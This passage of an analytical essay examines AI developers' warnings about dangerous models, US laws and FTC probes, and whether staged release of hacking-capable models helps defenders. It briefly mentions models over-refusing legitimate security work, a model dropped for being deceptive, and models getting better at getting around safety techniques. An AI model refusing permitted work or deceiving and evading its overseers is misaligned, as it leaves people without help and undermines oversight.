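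The capability probably made officials willing to act, and Amazon's report probably determined when they did. Anthropic's statements influenced how officials understood both. This is a judgement about likelihood, because the decisive conversations were private and most of the people who described them had an interest in how they themselves came across.

Five cases from two companies are too few to establish how statements relate to government action. The 2026 cases also affected one another, so the five are not independent. The table includes only cases in which the public heard about a model. It would omit a company that quietly kept a dangerous model in-house, whether or not it told the government, and a warning that officials considered and ignored.

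### How naming a threat can license emergency measures

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority presents a problem as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that normal politics would not allow. Calling something a threat is only an attempt at securitisation, and it fails if the audience is not persuaded.

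GPT-2 fits the theory as a failed attempt, because OpenAI's warning persuaded neither Congress nor many researchers. The form of the June order also fits the theory, because Lutnick issued it without public comment, interagency review or a new law.

It fits Anthropic's role less well. Lutnick, not Amodei, invoked national security to take the models offline. Amodei had asked for a new law, which is a matter of ordinary politics. But Anthropic could not control how others used its warning, and by describing the danger in such strong terms before any such law existed, the company made emergency powers look more reasonable than they otherwise would have.

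The theory deliberately sets aside whether a threat is real, so it cannot be used to distinguish a justified emergency from a manufactured one. Independent tests like AISI's are a better guide to that.

### How statements acquire legal force

Some of a developer's statements now have legal consequences, whatever officials think of its warnings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

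The act also forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so in principle a company could break the law by inventing a danger to attract attention.

Much depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of one of these kinds:

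- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a false claim that a model could attack a power grid by itself would probably count, but a false claim that it helps criminals write exploits might not, because a person would be directing the attack. Much of what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in April concerned the second danger. The definition also excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model, so Anthropic's argument in June that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same things would not fit the exclusion.

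What the law requires a developer to disclose about a withheld model depends on who uses it. A company that lets outsiders use a model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and this would normally cover a programme like Glasswing. If the model stays in-house, as GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did, the developer doesn't have to publish a report, but it must still send the state's emergency services office regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

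New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it applied to none of the events of 2026. The bill text has the same rule on false statements and the same good-faith exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

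These fines are tiny for the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* put Anthropic's annualized revenue in June at more than $47 billion, or about $1 million every eleven minutes. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new AI law. In Senate testimony, the FTC (2026) described its "broad mandate to protect Americans from unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its long-standing policy, a company can deceive customers by omitting something important as well as by making a false claim. An unfair practice can be illegal even if the company has made no claim.

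On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI covered more of the company's own statements. It asked for all public statements about what its products could do and all disclosures about their limits and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

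With both sets of documents, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model" is specific enough to check. There is no sign that it was false, and a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. But the FTC's power applies more readily to claims that a model is safe than to claims that it is dangerous. A customer who bought a product because the company called it safe can clearly be misled, but it is hard to see how being told that a model is too dangerous to buy would harm a customer.

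### Costly signal or cheap talk

Any developer can call its model dangerous, but one that withholds the model also gives up sales. In Michael Spence's 1973 account of signalling in job markets, a signal is convincing if it is harder for a pretender to send than for someone telling the truth. The classic example is a degree, which takes a capable student less effort to earn than a less capable one.

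Withholding a model does not easily pass that test. A company whose model is unimpressive gives up little by keeping it off the market, so a company that falsely claims its model is dangerous may lose less than an honest developer. OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2 in 2019 and lost almost nothing in sales. Anthropic gave up much more, since organisations lobbied it for two months to get Mythos Preview. Their lobbying shows that the model was valuable, but not that it was dangerous. Anthropic also recovered some of what it gave up through publicity. When it launched Fable 5, the main selling point was that the public could finally use a Mythos-class model.

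OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is more convincing in one respect, because calling a model "deceptive" does not help sell it. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems, since a replacement came out only weeks after the planned launch.

Anthropic's claim was credible because others could test it. Giving a model to AISI before making dramatic claims would have been a serious risk for a company with an ordinary model, and much less of one for an honest company, because the institute might have published poor results. Specific commitments can add credibility in the same way. If Anthropic had published in April the exact test its safeguards had to pass before a wider release, outsiders could have caught it if it broke its word. It set no such threshold, so its promise to wait was less credible.

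### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Kahn reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The argument is that frightening statements create demand for rules, large developers help write them, and small rivals cannot afford to comply.

There is some evidence for the charge. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. It also records that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and let companies keep assessments of internal use confidential. The act requires large developers to do something most of them already did. In Washington, the largest developers commented on a review framework that many smaller ones could not read. However, the analysis does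 not show who asked for California's changes, and a company's support for the bill does not show that it sought them.

The best reply is in the text of SB 53, which places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up below that threshold does not have to publish a framework. A company trying to burden its small rivals would have wanted the rules to cover them. New York's law has the same threshold and bills large developers for the cost of running it. Amodei's June proposal is more open to that criticism, because it would require outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever its developer's revenue. Few small companies can afford to train such a model, though.

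A self-interested strategy can backfire, which weakens another point in Anthropic's defence, that the government used its powers against the company first. It is more useful to consider the company's interests and its claims separately. Anthropic would benefit from some of the rules it favours, which is a good reason to check who pays for them. But AISI watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network, and Anthropic's interests have no bearing on that result.

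### Whether developers now say less

After Anthropic's experience in June, a company might keep quiet about its next model. The cloud analyst David Linthicum raised a similar concern in comments to Fortune (2026), warning of a "chilling effect" on research and saying OpenAI might hesitate before shipping.

The documents that followed show no obvious sign that OpenAI fell silent. It kept publishing risk ratings and unflattering findings about its models, and it told a newspaper why it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

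Anthropic kept warning too. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, which became public on October 26, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, it also stated that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Investors can sue over risks a company fails to mention, so lawyers encourage companies to disclose bad news in a prospectus. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was still warning about risks, but weaker evidence of what it would volunteer elsewhere.

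Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", but it expected to keep taking them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed immigration action against its staff among the possible consequences (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*).

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the prospectus came out. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, took this as apparent confirmation of the warning, but the commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI and said that people at other AI companies had received demands. The June order seems to have done little lasting harm to Anthropic's prospects. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation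 Forecast* (2026) found that the order barely changed the central forecast for the listing, which went ahead in November.

This evidence does not rule out that developers have become more cautious about what they disclose. Readers cannot tell from a published document what was left out, and no known study has compared the detail or tone of system cards from before and after June. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something when they release a model, but they could make it vaguer. The rule against misleading statements gives them another reason to do so, since a cautious lawyer may prefer a bland sentence to a frank one that turns out to be wrong.

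Keeping quiet has also become risky. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. The law firm Pillsbury was already advising developers to keep clear records of their capability tests and release decisions, in case they have to explain them to regulators. If a developer keeps these records but says little in public, investigators can demand them and find out what it knew.

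## Staged release against broad availability

Withholding a model with strong hacking skills gives defenders time, which is useful only if people repair software before attackers get an equally good tool. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, and by November figures were available on how much they had repaired. Other strong models went on public sale in the meantime, which allows a rough comparison between staged release and broad availability.

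### A simple model of the head start

Suppose a new model can find a certain number of serious flaws. Defenders get it first. Some months later attackers get a comparable tool, perhaps by downloading an open-weight model or by getting past the safeguards on a public one. They can no longer use the flaws that defenders have found and patched by then. The gain from delay is the share of flaws patched during the head start:

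gain = patches per month × months of head start ÷ flaws that attackers could find

The gain cannot exceed 100%. If there are 1,000 flaws and defenders patch 50 a month, a six-month head start protects against 30% of them. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and that a flaw is harmless once the maintainers publish a patch, but neither assumption is quite true.

### How many flaws Glasswing has fixed

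Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and pays six security firms to check some of the findings. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2, nearly seven months after Glasswing began.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
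| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. Its count of real flaws also includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers do not plan to fix.

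There are too few people to check and repair the flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, thinks the results fall well short of Anthropic's claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that does not match the dashboard. The figure is probably too low, since VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. But an outsider cannot easily confirm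 the 629 either, because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without announcing it.

Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Curl is a heavily examined program in which Mythos Preview had found little. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

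Garrity also treated a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. Better evidence for Garrity's point is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, attackers may be able to as well.

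The dashboard leaves out code that Glasswing's partners own, where repairs seem to go much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Claude Security's customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so those repairs did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

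### The model with numbers

As an illustration, suppose attackers with a comparable tool could find the 6,000 or so flaws that the outside firms had confirmed. Maintainers patched 629 flaws in nearly seven months, or about 90 a month. The pace had not changed much by autumn, when the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 in roughly two months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of October 2026, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. At 90 patches a month, a head start of 6.5 months would let defenders patch 585 flaws, or about 10% of the 6,000.

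| Patches per month | 2 months | 4 months | 6.5 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (half the present rate) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 90 (present rate) | 3% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 450 | 15% | 30% | 49% | 90% |
| 900 | 30% | 60% | 98% | 100% |

Anthropic waited two months before selling Fable 5, so the two-month column shows the gain if attackers had immediately got past its safeguards and used its full hacking skills. The four-month column uses the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the open-weight lag. The one-year column would apply only if rivals were much further behind than they are.

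At the present patching rate, doubling the head start from 6.5 months to 13 would raise the gain from 10% to 20%. Patching ten times as fast would raise it to 98% without a longer head start. That rate is plausible, since Claude Security's customers patched flaws at a pace of about 3,000 a month, though in their own code and with no published breakdown by severity.

The number of flaws that attackers could find is the least certain part of the calculation. If 94% of all 37,966 candidate flaws are real, as in the reviewed sample, the gain falls from 10% to under 2%. The backlog is also growing, since Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates between September and November while maintainers patched about 200 flaws.

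The gain may be larger than the percentages indicate, though, because some flaws matter far more than others and Anthropic prioritizes the most severe. Patching one flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, probably did more good than patching a hundred obscure ones. That flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user.

### How quickly attackers catch up

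Epoch AI's estimate is based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from between six and ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.

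These averages may understate the head start from Mythos Preview. It was well ahead of the trend in building exploits, so rivals probably needed longer than usual to match it. But an attacker with a weaker model can skip the hardest part, finding the flaw, because a published fix reveals where it was. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

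Once a patch is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so users are safer the sooner they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if no one has installed it. A head start of six months is worth less if hospitals and small businesses take another six months to update.

Safeguards will not slow attackers much once they have a good open-weight model. CAISI says GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The model refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

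### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers noticed several bugs in it that looked worrying, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release for less than a month, to find a way to take over machines running PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that the audits behind the discovery used both OpenAI and Google models.

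According to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a small group then kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. On October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to appear on forums, and Calif then accidentally published a video of its working exploit. The next morning, the supplier Chainguard published software that already contained the fix, from which a skilled reader might have worked out the flaw. PHP's maintainers released the patches that day, October 21, a day before the planned disclosure, The Hacker News reported.

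Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit them came on October 17, and that mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* on October 22 that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials did not yet know of any that had worked, but some Japanese banks had gone offline.

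By October 28, hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and broken into a network connected to the US government, according to Corvin (2026) in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. But two days later Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

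Supporters of broad availability can point out that a model on general sale helped to find a flaw that experts had failed to understand for two years. Attackers could have bought access to the same model since July, but none is known to have used the flaw before October 17. However, OpenAI staff took part in the research, so it is unclear whether an ordinary customer, with the usual safeguards in place, could have done the same.

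The episode also gives some support to the case for delay, because without the ten weeks of secrecy, attackers would have known of the flaws for more than two months before any patch existed. However, this was a delay in disclosing particular flaws, which is normal practice in software security and does not require withholding a model. The difficult repair took ten weeks, over a third of a 6.5-month head start, even though PHP, unlike many open-source projects, has a foundation behind it.

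### Evidence of other attacks

Tests of models' capabilities do not measure how often criminals use them. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reported that in May, Google's threat researchers linked a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw to AI. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google and the tool's maker disclosed the flaw before the group could begin a planned mass attack. Anthropic had not yet sold any Mythos-class model to the public, so withholding Mythos Preview had not kept this group from getting useful help.

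Researchers also used AI to find a combination of flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, that could give an attacker control of a whole site. CyberInsider reported that the security company Patchstack was already seeing attempts to exploit them in its customers' logs. Anthropic's *Security* lists a report, published in September, on operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months, in which people tried to use Claude for malicious purposes.

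VulnCheck has identified 442 flaws that Anthropic found, and so far knows of attacks using 2 of them, one a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. Garrity thinks the danger was exaggerated. Another explanation is that Anthropic's private reports worked as intended and let maintainers fix the flaws before attackers learned of them. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and it doesn't cover flaws that attackers found by themselves or the thousands that Anthropic has not yet made public.

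Attackers use AI, and the PHP flaws led to break-ins. But the surge in successful attacks that some people feared had not happened by early December. By then, anyone had been able to buy a safeguarded Mythos-class model for six months, apart from the eighteen-day suspension. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks may be higher.

### The costs of restricted access

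Organisations outside the chosen group had to wait. By June, about 200 of the many thousands of organisations that run important software could use Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited more than three months after Anthropic offered it access.

Waiting for a model does less harm if attackers have to wait too. A hospital without Mythos Preview is no worse off against criminals who also lack it, unless they get a comparable tool first or can already find flaws in its systems by older methods. Anthropic has reduced the harm by sharing the model's results more widely than the model itself. In August it began using Mythos 5 to scan code for business customers, who see what it finds but cannot give it other tasks. It also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).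 In October it merged its access programmes into three tiers for vetted users, but the experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. At launch, the classifiers on Fable 5 were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both dangerous and harmless requests. The rate could be much higher among security professionals, whose ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in involving OpenAI's models, American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) called this proof that GLM-5.2 is useful to defenders. The refusals protected no one in this case, because an open-weight model could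 do the work.

Restricting access also hinders outside research. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Only about a fifth of Anthropic's findings appear in its ledger, and many of those entries are hashes that reveal nothing yet. Researchers who cannot run a model have to rely on the developer or on the few institutions it gives access to. AISI's tests show that independent work is still possible when access is restricted, but a single institute cannot try everything that thousands of researchers would.

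Restricted access probably favours large firms, though no known study has measured by how much. The eleven launch partners included some of the world's biggest technology companies, which could repair their products and learn to use the model while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic chose large companies partly because a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects far more people than one by a start-up. It has also given credits to open-source projects, which helps some of the smallest organisations but does little for a small company that sells its own software.

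Defenders who build their work around one restricted model depend on its supplier and the supplier's government, as Fable 5's customers learned in June.

### Why biology is different

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also considered whether anyone has the resources to look for a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. They thought disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but warned against assuming the same about AI research in general.

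Most software flaws can be patched, and a maintainer can send a patch to millions of machines at once. Glasswing's main difficulty is the shortage of people to write and install patches. Two students reproduced GPT-2 within six months, so people who wanted to misuse it would have got it anyway, and there was no similar fix for readers who believed false news.

In biology, nobody can patch the human body's weakness to a new virus. Vaccines and treatments take a long time to develop, and governments then have to get them to billions of people. In the head-start model, the number of patches per month is close to zero, so even a long delay helps little. Delay can still help if governments use it to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders or to stockpile treatments. Otherwise, a developer that believes its model is dangerous has reason to withhold the dangerous part indefinitely.

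In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, with downloadable weights. The institute had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. Researchers could use it at once for most of biology, but it was less useful for work on human viral diseases, including vaccines.

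The protection was also incomplete. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people and restored some of the missing ability. The Arc Institute could not take back the weights, but anyone who restores the ability still has to make a virus in a laboratory.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness can argue from Glasswing's own results that if too few people are available to repair software, it makes little sense to limit who may use the best tool for the job. The people who know a program best can usually fix it fastest, and most of them were not on Anthropic's list. They could use a strong model to check reports and to write and test patches.

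Restricted access also concentrates knowledge of software flaws in one place, where it could be stolen. Anthropic has tens of thousands of candidate flaws that it has not reported to maintainers. An intruder who stole that list would have many possible ways to break into software, without having to do most of the searching. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, though there is no sign that they saw such a list.

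Attackers will get comparable tools within months whether or not developers withhold their models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that this has made the dispute over withholding models pointless. In its interpretation, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree, having accepted that nobody can confine these abilities to well-meaning users, and want organisations to prepare. Z.ai defended the release of GLM-5.3 on similar grounds, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights.

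### The case for delay

The shortage of people to make repairs is also an argument for delay. A broad release gives everyone a faster way to find flaws but does not add maintainers. Some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down when about fifty organisations had the model. If thousands of people had used it to search the same code, maintainers would have received many more reports, including false and duplicate ones, and would still have had to deal with every real flaw. An attacker would have needed only one working flaw and could have used it the day they found it.

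Delaying a release has value even though tools spread within months. Even a gain of 10% can prevent a great deal of harm if it covers the flaws that would have caused the most damage. Developers can also use the time to build safeguards. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-class model, and less than three weeks later it judged its own good enough to sell Fable 5. Without the delay, it would have had to sell the model unprotected or rush the safeguards.

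A developer cannot take back published weights that turn out to be dangerous. When nobody knows how much harm a model could do, this is a reason to start with restricted access, which the developer can widen later. The reason is weaker for a hosted service, because the developer can switch it off.

### When each approach works better

Delay is most useful when rivals are far behind and the first users can repair the software themselves. Mozilla, for example, owns Firefox's code and can send updates straight to users. Delay is much less useful for a volunteer project with hundreds of reports waiting, unless the AI developer also pays for repairs. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Under the head-start model, this shift would help more than a few extra months of secrecy.

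The case for restricting a model weakens once attackers can download one that is about as good. Releasing the restricted model then adds little risk, while withholding it still hampers outside defenders. By October 2026, attackers could download a model with the skills of GLM-5.3, but not necessarily one that could build the more difficult exploits that the strongest closed models can. Limiting those capabilities to vetted users may still give defenders some time.

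A developer can also combine the two approaches by selling a safeguarded service widely, giving vetted defenders the full model, and keeping the weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted roughly this arrangement by autumn. It avoids many of the drawbacks of a closed programme, but it works only if the safeguards stop most attackers and the vetting is quick enough for a defender during an emergency. When Hugging Face needed help during an investigation, it got that help from the open-weight model.
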